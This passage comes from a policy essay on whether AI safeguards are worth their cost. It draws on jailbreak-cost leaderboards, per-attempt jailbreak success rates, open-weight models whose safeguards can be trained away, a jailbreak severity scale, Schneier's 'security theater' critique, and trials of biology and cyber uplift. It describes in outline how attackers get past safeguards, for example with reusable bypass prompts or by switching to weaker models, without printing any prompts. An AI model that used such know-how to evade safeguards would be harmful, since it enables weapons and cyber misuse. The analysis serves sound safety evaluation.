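| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and is a lower bound on the cost of a universal jailbreak, if one exists. FAR.AI argues that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try several others, so overall security depends heavily on the weakest frontier models within reach. For any particular task, the attacker only needs to break the cheapest model to jailbreak among those good enough to do it. If Grok 4.5 can do the task, the attacker's cost stays at $58 even if the cost of breaking Fable 5 doubles.

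FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which can work better against strong defenses, so finding no successes doesn't show that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are secure. Zero successes in 1,000 random attacks is also consistent with a true success rate of about three in 1,000. The costs assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices. The automated graders missed about 24% of the successful answers that human reviewers identified and counted about 2% of the failures as successes, so the totals for the weaker models are probably too low.

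FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or how much they would help an attacker. Jailbreaks can make a model less capable, as the tests on Claude Opus 4 showed, though the FAR.AI report cites newer research in which this loss disappears as models improve. FAR.AI's tests therefore show that switching from Fable 5 to Grok 4.5 is easy, but not how much useful help an attacker loses by switching.

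The August 2026 leaderboard from F5 Labs, a security company's research arm, offers a rough comparison. Grok 4.5's average capability score was 53.8%, not far below Fable 5's 59.9%, but its security score was 45.2, the lowest on the board, compared with 98.0 for Fable 5. The previous version, Grok 4.3, had scored 70.3 on security. Using random search, FAR.AI also found more universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 than in Grok 4.3, although the biological ones had been fixed in the newer model. A rival's new release can therefore quickly reduce the value of Anthropic's safeguards, even if Anthropic changes nothing.

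Gray Swan's more recent *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer models and reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons, it is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, all released in November 2026. For biological weapons, the rates are 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%. If attempts are independent, an attacker asking about chemical weapons would need an average of about 71 attempts to jailbreak Astra and about 18 to jailbreak Neon. In Gray Swan's public contest that month, success rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which on the same assumption means averages of about 333 and nine attempts. One successful attempt is much easier to achieve than a universal jailbreak, so these figures can't show whether the gap has narrowed since July.

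### Models that anyone can download

An attacker who downloads a model avoids its developer's classifiers, account bans and identity checks. Developers of open-weight models publish the files that make up the trained model, so anybody with suitable hardware can run a private copy. Only the safeguards built into the model remain, and users can train those away. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found this takes minutes and a few dozen training examples.

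Some downloadable models are easy to misuse even without retraining. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in 98% to 100% of attempts. A public jailbreak for the previous version still worked unchanged. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when testers used a short bypass that they could reuse for every question.

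An attacker who switches to an open-weight model loses more the further that model trails the frontier. The best open-weight models are some months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro led them on Artificial Analysis's progress index as of December 3, 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Researchers say open-weight models are closing the gap between China and the United States (CBS News, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*).

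A general ranking doesn't measure how much a model would help with a weapon, especially after somebody has retrained it for that purpose. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested this by training gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" risk level for biology. At that time, somebody blocked by the best closed models would have lost real help by switching to gpt-oss. Open and closed models have both improved greatly since then, so the test would have to be repeated on a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro to tell how much an attacker would lose by switching today.

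Moonshot tried to make its model less useful to attackers by removing cyberattack material from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous version had scored 33%, so the removal took away only about a sixth of the improvement, and the released model was still far better at hacking than the last one. Removing material does have one advantage over refusals, because a jailbreak can't recover what the model never learned. An attacker would have to supply the missing material through further training or in the prompt.

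Gomes argues that restricting access can move risky activity from settings where somebody can audit it to settings with little oversight. A private copy of a model has no monitoring team, so nobody can ban the user or warn the police. Most of Gomes's evidence concerns smuggled chips and ordinary office workers. In one survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% had evidence or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organization had prohibited. This evidence shows that people work around restrictions, but not that attackers do so at the same rate.

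The argument still gives companies a reason to choose a fallback over a refusal in some cases. The bird flu researcher, for example, stayed on Anthropic's weakest models for weeks, under monitoring. A refusal might have sent that person to a downloaded model, where nobody would have noticed the project.

### A severity score that falls over time

In July 2026, Anthropic proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which rates jailbreaks taking into account what attackers could do anyway. It has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic modeled the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which the software industry uses to rate security flaws, and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies.

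Raters score a jailbreak on four things:

- Capability gain: how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth: how many different targets or types of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily attackers can find or obtain the technique.

The sum gives a provisional level, which raters can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, they stop and give the jailbreak a 0, however broad, easy and well known it is.

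Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find this flaw would have been serious at the time, assuming that no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate a 0 today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. By the same reasoning, the Amazon bypass of June would rate a 0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models could match it.

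On this scale, a jailbreak's severity depends on the alternatives available at the time, and so does the value of the safeguard that blocks it. The fourth layer in the earlier example prevents $2 million of harm a year and costs $1 million. Suppose rival models catch up steadily over a year, so that displacement rises from zero to 100%. The layer then prevents $750,000 of harm in the first six months and $250,000 in the next six, at a cost of $500,000 each time. It breaks even over the full year, but the company should remove it after six months because from then on it costs more than the harm it prevents.

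A company should therefore review a layer when competitors release new models, as well as when its own model changes. Anthropic's rules already partly reflect this. For Fable 5, it aims to block the discovery of software vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, and to treat the rest as lower risk. If it follows that rule consistently, it will block fewer kinds of work as competitors improve, and honest users will face fewer false alarms.

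Capability gain already measures how much the jailbreak helps compared with other available tools. An analyst who uses capability gain as u in the benefit formula, then multiplies by 1 − s for attackers who switch to those tools, discounts for the alternatives twice and undervalues the safeguard.

Choosing the baseline for a jailbreak's severity is also difficult. If the baseline includes jailbroken rival models, which attackers can use, then one company's weak safeguards lower the measured severity of everyone else's jailbreaks. If it excludes them, safeguards get credit for preventing harm that attackers could still do with a rival model. Rival models should count when one company is deciding about one layer, because they exist whatever that company decides. But if every company reasons this way, each can use the others' weak safeguards to justify doing nothing.

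### What a temporary lead can protect

Two models with similar average capability may differ greatly in the most dangerous work. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the attack 36% of the time, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time completes it only 12% of the time. If blocked attackers could get only the second model, s would be at most about one-third. A safeguard is therefore most valuable on tasks where only the newest models succeed and least valuable where older models already succeed almost every time.

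Even if other models will catch up within months, the delay can prevent some harm rather than only postpone it. While only the protected model can find a certain kind of flaw, its developer can give verified defenders access to it. If they fix 20% of the remaining flaws each month, and an open-weight model gives everyone the same ability after six months, only about 26% of the flaws will be left by then. But this depends on defenders using the time. A classifier that blocks them along with the attackers slows their repairs, which is another reason to pair strict safeguards with verified access. In biology the same delay may do less good, since developing and stockpiling a vaccine can take much longer than patching software.

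Switching also takes effort. The attacker has to find another model, learn its weaknesses and check whether its answers are reliable, and some will give up or attempt something less harmful. FAR.AI adds in its announcement that an attacker who tries one model after another may attract enough attention to get caught. The low prices on its leaderboard suggest that effort alone won't stop a committed attacker, at least while the weakest hosted models remain as weak as they were in July.

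The behavior of banned users is some evidence that other models don't serve them as well as Claude. The operator of the chikungunya platform soon came back to Claude, and criminals steal keys to use it. Few people would do that if a model they could download for free worked just as well. However, Anthropic can observe only the attackers who return, so we can't use its cases to estimate what share of attackers were satisfied with another model.

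A company could estimate displacement more directly with an experiment. It could give two groups of testers the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous task and let them use any model, including downloaded ones. Only one group's version of the company's model would have the new layer. The difference between the groups' completion rates would measure the layer's benefit after displacement, provided that the testers were as skilled and persistent as real attackers. A test confined to the company's own model can't measure this.

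### Raising the floor together

Common standards reduce displacement by strengthening the models that blocked attackers would try next. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models, and 20 attackers a year are willing to try both, each causing an expected loss of $10 million. Perfect safeguards on one model would prevent no harm, because all 20 attackers would use the other, but perfect safeguards on both would prevent $200 million of harm. If each company's safeguards cost $10 million, the benefit-to-cost ratio is zero for a company that acts alone and 10 for the two together. Neither company would buy the safeguards based on its own marginal calculation, which makes this a case for regulation or an industry agreement.

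FAR.AI has proposed such a floor, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires a model to withstand a defined set of common jailbreaks using defenses that other developers have already published and deployed. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require AI systems they buy to meet the standard. A model that passes could still be vulnerable to other attacks, but bringing Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro up to the standard would close the two cheapest routes on the July leaderboard. Doing so would also make Anthropic's and OpenAI's existing safeguards more valuable without either company spending more.

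Companies also need a common way to compare and report failures. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed an industry rating for jailbreaks based on capability gain, scope and ease of use (Ferreira, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, 2026). Reporting is less advanced. According to Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer researchers a concrete way to report jailbreaks, and developers dispute how severe the findings are and set their own deadlines for fixing them. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. A shared standard should also measure both.

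Standards for hosted models can't do much about open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Even if every hosted model met FAR.AI's standard, an attacker could still remove the safeguards from the best open-weight model and use that. Better protection of hosted models would then prevent harm only where a hosted model can do something dangerous that the open-weight model can't.

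## When a safeguard is security theater

If every attacker a safeguard blocks moves to another model, the safeguard prevents no harm, but it may still reassure customers and governments. The American security technologist Bruce Schneier coined the term "security theater" for such measures in 2003. His *Beyond Security Theater* (2009) defines it as measures that make people feel more secure without making them any safer. One example is the National Guard troops who stood in American airports with unloaded guns after the September 11 attacks in 2001. By 2007, the head of the TSA had also used the term when announcing a policy change, according to *Everything We Know About Security Is Wrong* (2007).

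### Feeling secure and being secure

Schneier distinguishes the reality of security, which depends on the probability of each risk and how well a measure reduces it, from the feeling of security, which may not match. Security theater appears when frightened people want something done and politicians want to be seen doing it. The resulting measures often target the details of the last attack, so they help only if the next attacker repeats them. In 2006, police used ordinary investigation to arrest a group planning to blow up airliners with liquid explosives. Schneier thinks they would have caught the group whatever its target or explosive.

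Schneier (2002), in *Crypto-Gram*, a monthly newsletter, had already proposed five questions for judging any security measure:

- What problem does it solve?
- How well does it solve the problem?
- What new security problems does it cause?
- What does it cost, socially as well as financially?
- Given those answers, is it worth the cost?

Schneier concluded that reinforcing cockpit doors and convincing passengers to fight back were the only airline security measures introduced since September 2001 that had real value. In November 2026, he told Newsweek that these were still the most consequential improvements and that much of the rest was theater. Rahmanan (2026) reports in *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* that other experts disagree about how much of TSA's work keeps people safe. Stewart and Mueller's figures support both of Schneier's choices. They also show that bomb-sniffing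 dogs give far more protection per dollar than air marshals, so the other measures vary too much to be judged together.

Security theater can still be worthwhile when people are more afraid than the facts justify, because it brings their sense of safety closer to reality. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) describes a hospital that put electronic tags on newborns' ankles to prevent abductions. About 233 abductions had occurred in the United States in 22 years, or one for every 375,000 births. The tags did little about a risk that small, but they were cheap and let mothers relax when a doctor took the baby away. Schneier still thinks that theater is usually a bad trade, and that it does harm when people end up feeling safer than they are.

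*Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater* argues that airport checkpoints before 2001 barely affected hijackings but were worthwhile because many people wouldn't have flown without them. The evidence is against both claims. Hijackings fell sharply after metal detectors arrived in 1973, and passenger numbers fell when airports began screening all checked bags in 2002. Anyone who counts reassurance as a benefit has to measure it, as they would any other benefit.

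### What tests found at airports

Behavior detection comes closest to fitting Schneier's definition of security theater. TSA began the program in 2007 and had spent about $900 million on it by 2013. That year, GAO examined four reviews covering more than 400 studies and found that people who rely on behavioral signs detect deception no better than chance, or only slightly better. Techdirt's *TSA's $1 Billion 'Behavioral Detection' Program* quotes GAO's accuracy figure of 54%. If officers are right 54% of the time about both attackers and honest passengers, they flag 54% of attackers and 46% of everybody else, so being flagged raises the odds that a passenger is an attacker by only about a sixth.

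A study by the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent, had found that officers using the program's signs identified more high-risk passengers, such as people with forged documents, than random selection did. But the officers knew which passengers had been randomly selected, which may have affected how they treated those passengers. The department disputed GAO's analysis and kept the program. Congress then withheld $25 million from TSA's headquarters budget until the agency reported its evidence. TSA cut its list of signs from 94 to 36 and later gave GAO 178 sources to support the remaining signs. GAO found valid evidence in three of the sources, covering eight of the 36 signs. TSA ended the program in fiscal year 2017 and moved the officers to ordinary screening.

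Officials have sometimes caught terrorists by noticing odd behavior. In *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings*, Roth (2015), the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, told the Senate about two cases. A customs officer searched the car of a nervous driver who was planning to bomb Los Angeles airport, and an immigration officer turned away a man who was meant to be the 20th hijacker of September 11. Roth still called TSA's behavior detection program expensive and ineffective. A few successes don't show how many attackers the same method misses or how many innocent people it flags.

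The main evidence against airport checkpoints comes from undercover tests. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) cites officials who said that testers that year got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off a metal detector, and the screener who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back. With only 70 attempts, the true catch rate could be from about 1% to 12%, well below the 30% that Stewart and Mueller assumed. At 5%, the checkpoint in their model would reduce risk by about half a percentage point instead of three.

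According to Roth, the auditors who ran the 2015 tests had no special knowledge or training, and they got consistent results at all eight airports they tested (the first news reports said "dozens"). The 2015 failures therefore don't fit the explanation TSA's head gave Congress in 2013 for earlier failures of this kind, which was that the testers were "super terrorists" who knew the agency's procedures and could hide things better than any real attacker.

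*TSA Airport Checks Are 'Disturbingly' Bad at Spotting Weapons* (Bach, 2017) cites an ABC News source who put the failure rate in a later round of tests at around 80%. If this figure and the earlier one are both right, the catch rate rose from about 5% to about 20% in two years. The official results are secret, so the public has to rely on leaks.

### Can a weak checkpoint still deter?

Defenders of checkpoints reply that screeners don't have to catch most weapons. Schneier made this argument himself in 2008, reasoning that a terrorist caught with a bomb faces arrest, so a decent chance of getting caught is enough to make the plan unattractive. But in *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints* (2015), he wrote that a 95% failure rate is bad because terrorists can build a plot around it.

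A simple calculation shows why the difference matters. Suppose an attacker gains V from success and loses K if caught, and screeners catch a share p of attempts. The attacker gives up when

p × K > (1 − p) × V

A 5% catch rate deters an attacker only if getting caught is more than 19 times as bad for them as success is good. At 20%, it needs to be more than four times as bad. A weak checkpoint can also be more effective against a large plot than against one person. If 19 people each carried a weapon and screeners had a 5% chance of catching each one, they would have a 62% chance of catching at least one. The 62% figure assumes the chances are independent, which they wouldn't be if all 19 used the same hiding place.

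Attackers respond to how likely they think they are to be caught, so a visible measure that detects almost nothing can still deter them until they find out how weak it is. This gives agencies a legitimate reason to keep detection rates secret, but secrecy also spares them embarrassment when their measures fail.

Deterrence is hard to measure because an attacker who gives up leaves no record. Attacks are also so rare that a period without them is weak evidence of deterrence. If attackers tried once every ten years on average, there would be a 37% chance of a decade without an attempt even if nothing deterred anyone. An agency can't easily remove a security layer from randomly chosen airports to compare results, and even a real fall in attacks on airliners might mean that attackers had switched to other targets.

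According to GAO, TSA studied how changing a measure's visibility, frequency or predictability might push attackers toward choices that suit the defenders. Such work can help TSA decide how to deploy its dogs or marshals, but it doesn't show how many attacks were prevented. In a passage quoted by Truthout, GAO also warned that adding more marshals may bring diminishing returns in deterrence.

### The end of the shoe rule

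The airport shoe rule is a classic response to the last attack. American screeners began asking passengers to take off their shoes after a man tried to detonate a shoe bomb on a flight in 2001, and TSA made it a formal rule in 2006, according to Travel Weekly's *It's official*. PreCheck members have kept their shoes on since 2013, as Axios' *TSA's shoe removal rule gets the boot* (2025) notes, and many other countries had already dropped the requirement. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended it for everyone on July 8, 2025.

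Noem credited better technology and multiple layers of screening for the end of mandatory shoe removal at airports, according to Michigan Public's *Shoes off at the airport?* (2025). She said the department had evaluated the equipment at each airport and was "fully confident" in it (Ali, *Homeland Security ends mandatory shoe removal at airport screening*, 2025). The official press release, *DHS to End 'Shoes-Off' Travel Policy* (2025), emphasized hospitality and shorter waits.

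Undercover tests soon cast doubt on the technology. On August 26, the department's inspector general sent Noem an urgent letter about a finding from covert checkpoint tests, according to a senator's statement on Capitol Releases. A classified report in November found that many full-body scanners couldn't effectively detect threats hidden in shoes, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. The investigators asked whether the new policy had been introduced before the technology could support it (CBS News' *A security warning, buried*). In 2026, Senator Duckworth of Illinois called the policy reckless and demanded its reversal (CBS News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its "shoes-on" policy*).

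If the audit is right, the old rule provided some security, because it sent shoes through an X-ray machine that could examine what the body scanner couldn't. Its value still depended on where else an attacker could hide a bomb. Suppose a bomb in a shoe gets through 95% of the time if passengers keep their shoes on and 50% of the time if they take them off, while a bomb taped to the attacker's back gets through 80% of the time under either rule. An attacker who knows this will hide the bomb in a shoe if shoes stay on and tape it to their back if shoes come off. The shoe rule then reduces the attacker's chance of success only from 95% to 80%.

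People who called the rule security theater and people who call its removal reckless could both be partly right, and the test results that might settle the question are secret.

### The charge against AI safeguards

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues applied Schneier's phrase "security theater" to red-teaming, a way of testing safeguards rather than a safeguard itself. They surveyed recent exercises and the research literature and found no agreement on what red-teaming meant or what role it could play in regulation. They accepted that companies might use it effectively in private, but argued that presenting it as a cure for every possible risk came close to security theater.

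Some red-teaming has become much more precise since then. AISI reports how many hours its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, and FAR.AI estimates how much finding one costs. Such results can embarrass a company, as they did Grok 4.5's developer, which makes it hard to dismiss the tests as security theater.

Later critics object more to what the tests leave out. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that red-teaming still focuses too narrowly on technical flaws in models and is only a small part of the tools that AI safety needs. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) defends the practice from experience while acknowledging "a healthy dose of skepticism" about its effectiveness. It describes red-teaming as imitating real attacks on a whole product, which goes beyond what tests of a model can show. Both papers hold that attacking a model in isolation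 is not enough.

People who call a safeguard theater may mean that it doesn't work, that it blocks only harmless requests, or that it works but serves public relations. Each claim needs different evidence.

Some safeguards don't work. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, five of seven layers made no detectable difference against one kind of attack. But the best classifiers aren't security theater, because they stop most of the attacks that get past a model's refusals. AISI's universal jailbreaks show only that safeguards are imperfect. A layer that makes an attacker work for hours instead of minutes still has some effect.

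The complaints about Fable 5 come closer to the charge that its safeguards stop only honest people. Security researchers blamed filters that reacted to keywords, and some harsher critics considered them a deal-breaker, according to *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*. Even an excellent classifier blocks mostly honest people, so a more useful measure is how much more likely it is to block a harmful request than a harmless one. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers stopped about 94% of the jailbreak attempts that got past refusals and blocked an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic, a ratio of about 250. For behavior detection at airports, the ratio was about 1.2.

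The ratio can be much worse for specialists. Suppose a classifier blocks 90% of harmful cybersecurity requests and 60% of legitimate security work. The ratio for security professionals is then only 1.5, even if it is in the hundreds for the average user. If skilled attackers disguise their requests and the classifier blocks only 40% of them, it blocks a larger share of honest experts' requests than of attackers'. The researchers' complaint would then be accurate for their field, and Anthropic could still truthfully say that the classifier works well overall. To settle such a dispute, a company has to publish both rates for the same kind of work.

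The public relations charge is about motives. Schneier observed in 2002 that nearly every company had a firewall, but most had installed it too badly for it to work. They bought firewalls because auditors demanded them, and because a company without one could look negligent in a lawsuit. Schneier (2007), in *CYA Security*, makes a similar point about officials, who respond to the incentives their superiors give them rather than to the security needs of the whole nation. AI companies also have regulators, customers and courts to satisfy.

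A safeguard adopted for a bad motive can still work, since a properly installed firewall keeps intruders out regardless of who demanded it. The motive matters more as a warning about which measures a company will choose and which figures it will publish. For example, a company can easily announce how many accounts it has banned, just as the TSA can announce how many weapons it has confiscated, but readers learn little from either total about the attackers who got through.

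### A test for one layer

Four requirements for a safeguard layer follow from these cases:

- **A stated threat.** The company says who the layer is meant to stop, and from doing what. This is Schneier's first question, and it prevents a company from defending a layer by changing its purpose.
- **A measured effect on attempts that get past the other layers.** Testers have to be free to switch methods, as an attacker barred from using a shoe would.
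- **Published failures.** The company reports how often the layer misses attacks and how often it blocks honest users.
- **A condition for removal.** The company says in advance what evidence would lead it to drop the layer. Behavior detection lasted a decade partly because TSA could keep it going while it looked for evidence.

Publishing failures can help attackers, and even Roth thought TSA was justified in keeping its detailed results secret. A company can limit the risk by publishing failure rates without describing the techniques. Hiding the rates protects AI models less than it protects airports, because an attacker can often test a model easily and without risking arrest. A layer that meets all four requirements isn't theater, but it may still not be worth its costs.

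| Layer | Stated threat | Effect on what other layers miss | Published failures | Condition for removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Broad | Unclear; tests usually count refusals first | Many, from companies and outside testers | None known |
| Weapons classifiers | Specific, in a written list | Input classifier stopped about 86% of sampled attacks that beat refusals | Jailbreaks and false positive rates | None known |
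| Account monitoring | Broad, illustrated by cases | No rate, only cases | Some, including users who came back after bans | None known |
| Classifier added after the Amazon bypass | One technique | Over 99% of that technique | No rate for the extra false alarms | None known |

Refusals look like a weak safeguard, but they cost a company so little to run that it has little reason to remove them. Of the four safeguards, classifiers that detect weapons-related content have the best evidence that they work.

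Monitoring is harder to judge. It has caught real cases, just as alert officers stopped the two terrorists at the border, but those catches don't show how much it misses. To find out, a company could have testers attempt a long, disguised project from ordinary accounts without telling the reviewers, then publish the share of testers caught in time. It could also compare how often monitoring flags those testers and honest specialists. Monitoring may also deter some people, since they risk a ban or a police report, but nobody can count them from the company's records.

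The classifier that Anthropic trained in June 2026 to get Fable 5 back online comes closest to theater, if weaker models really could give the same help. Schneier's concession is the best defense of it, because the government's fear may have exceeded the danger, and a reassuring measure helped restore a useful model to everyone.

The comparison with the hospital tags is limited, though, because a tag comes off when the baby goes home, while the classifier's false alarms continue. A figure like "over 99%" could also lead officials to think a danger has gone when attackers can get the same help from another model. Anthropic could have promised to retire the classifier once government testers confirmed that other available models gave the same help as the bypass. In September, it allowed Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which is close to most of what the Amazon prompts had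 obtained. If Anthropic had made that promise, this decision would also have required it to explain why any part of the June classifier was still needed.

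## Deciding when the harm is rare, catastrophic and hard to estimate

A safeguard that stops real attempts at misuse may still not be worth its costs if those attempts would have done little damage. The damage depends on how many people try, how much the model helps them and how much harm they do when they succeed. In biology, researchers have run controlled trials of how much models help, but the number of attempts and the likely damage are mostly guesswork. There are long records of cybercrime attacks and losses, but it is hard to tell how much AI adds to the damage.

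### How much a model helps a novice in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little laboratory experience and were given access to a fully equipped lab. Their tasks modeled the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the ordinary internet. Both groups received safety training, but nobody taught them how to work in a lab or told them which materials they needed.

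Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the models' true effect could be anything from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. There were some signs that the models helped. The group with models did better on 21 of the 22 tracked steps and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. After pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

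Tests at a computer had very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give.

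One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. If lab work requires a lot of it, even perfect advice will leave a novice stuck, and better models won't help much. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives a less reassuring explanation, based on participants' chat logs and notebooks: many of them had plans that couldn't have worked. In one task, participants had to choose DNA fragments and then join them in the lab. Of the 60 people with models who ordered materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. But many had ordered several fragments, and 27 ended up using a wrong combination. Another four used the wrong method. Of the 29 whose plans could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded.

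The models often gave bad advice about choosing the fragments, which requires no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. The real gain would probably be smaller, because people who noticed bad advice may also have been better at lab work. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic lab skills.

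Earlier trials were too small to settle the matter. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 exercise with 15 teams, which found no significant uplift, and two laboratory pilots with eight and ten people. Newer models help more with written plans. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card, describes an Anthropic trial in which people using the model as an agent averaged 0.68 out of 1 on a virology protocol, compared with 0.27 for the control group. Participants with Mythos Preview still made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those with the older Opus 4.6.

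Decisions about safeguards depend on how a model compares with what an attacker could use instead. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that compared its new model with Kimi K3, which was already available, rather than with the internet. Novices planned how to reconstruct a virus that could serve as a weapon, and graders checked each plan for 14 elements it would need to work. The trial was too small for a statistically significant result, and it covered one pathogen and no lab work. But a larger trial with this design would measure the marginal risk of releasing a model much better than a comparison with the internet does.

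### What developers conclude

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In September 2026, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It came to the same conclusions about Claude Opus 5.5 later that month.

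Some of the evidence on Mythos 5.2 comes from an exercise that gave participants 16 hours to work on difficult scientific problems with the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's system card. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. However, no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how original its ideas were.

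Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of the second threshold but objects that Anthropic hasn't explained what score would have crossed it. He also doubts that this method will detect the decisive improvement in advance. Such exercises take many expert hours, so they are hard to repeat for every release. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the evidence on Mythos 5.1, raises this reliance on human labor as a concern.

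None of these results gives the uplift term in the benefit formula directly, because each is a ratio that must be applied to a baseline probability. Suppose a novice without a model has a 0.1% chance of making a working weapon, though that figure is itself a guess. If a model makes success 1.4 times as likely, it adds 0.04 percentage points. If the effect is as large as in the computer tests, the model adds about 0.3 points, over seven times as much.

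The number of attempts is no better known. Anthropic cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programs, but states have their own scientists, so a safeguard aimed at novices wouldn't affect them much. Records of past misuse mostly concern weaker models. In Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers the investigations described earlier, the only case involving a Fable or Mythos model concerned distillation.

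### A risk model for cybercrime

Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of particular kinds of cyberattack. Each multiplies the number of attackers by how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage from a successful attack. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers divided the attack into steps, using a standard catalog of hackers' techniques. They then asked human experts, and language models imitating experts, how much an AI system with a given score on two hacking benchmarks would change each number. A simulation combined the answers many thousands of times to show the range of possible losses. The results suggest that AI makes attacks more effective, faster and able to reach more targets.

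The benchmark scores are measurements, and past incidents give some basis for estimating attacks and losses without AI. But experts have to judge how much a given score would change real attacks. The estimate of how much harm a safeguard could prevent depends on that judgment, so it can't be more reliable than the experts' answers.

Small errors in those answers multiply. Suppose experts think that a model increases the number of attackers by 20%, the number of attacks per attacker by 50%, the chance of success by 30% and the damage per successful attack by 10%. Total losses would then rise by a factor of 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.3 × 1.1, or about 2.6. If each of the four factors is really a fifth lower, losses rise by only about 5%. That would remove nearly all of the case for an expensive safeguard, even though each of the four estimates seemed reasonable.

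Cybercrime is common enough that analysts can check their predictions against actual losses. If a kind of attack costs businesses $1 billion a year and researchers predict that a new AI model will more than double that, insurers should notice within a year or two whether losses have risen that much, and researchers can then correct their estimates. Biological catastrophes are too rare for researchers to correct estimates of their risk this way in time to be useful.

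### How likely the catastrophe has to be

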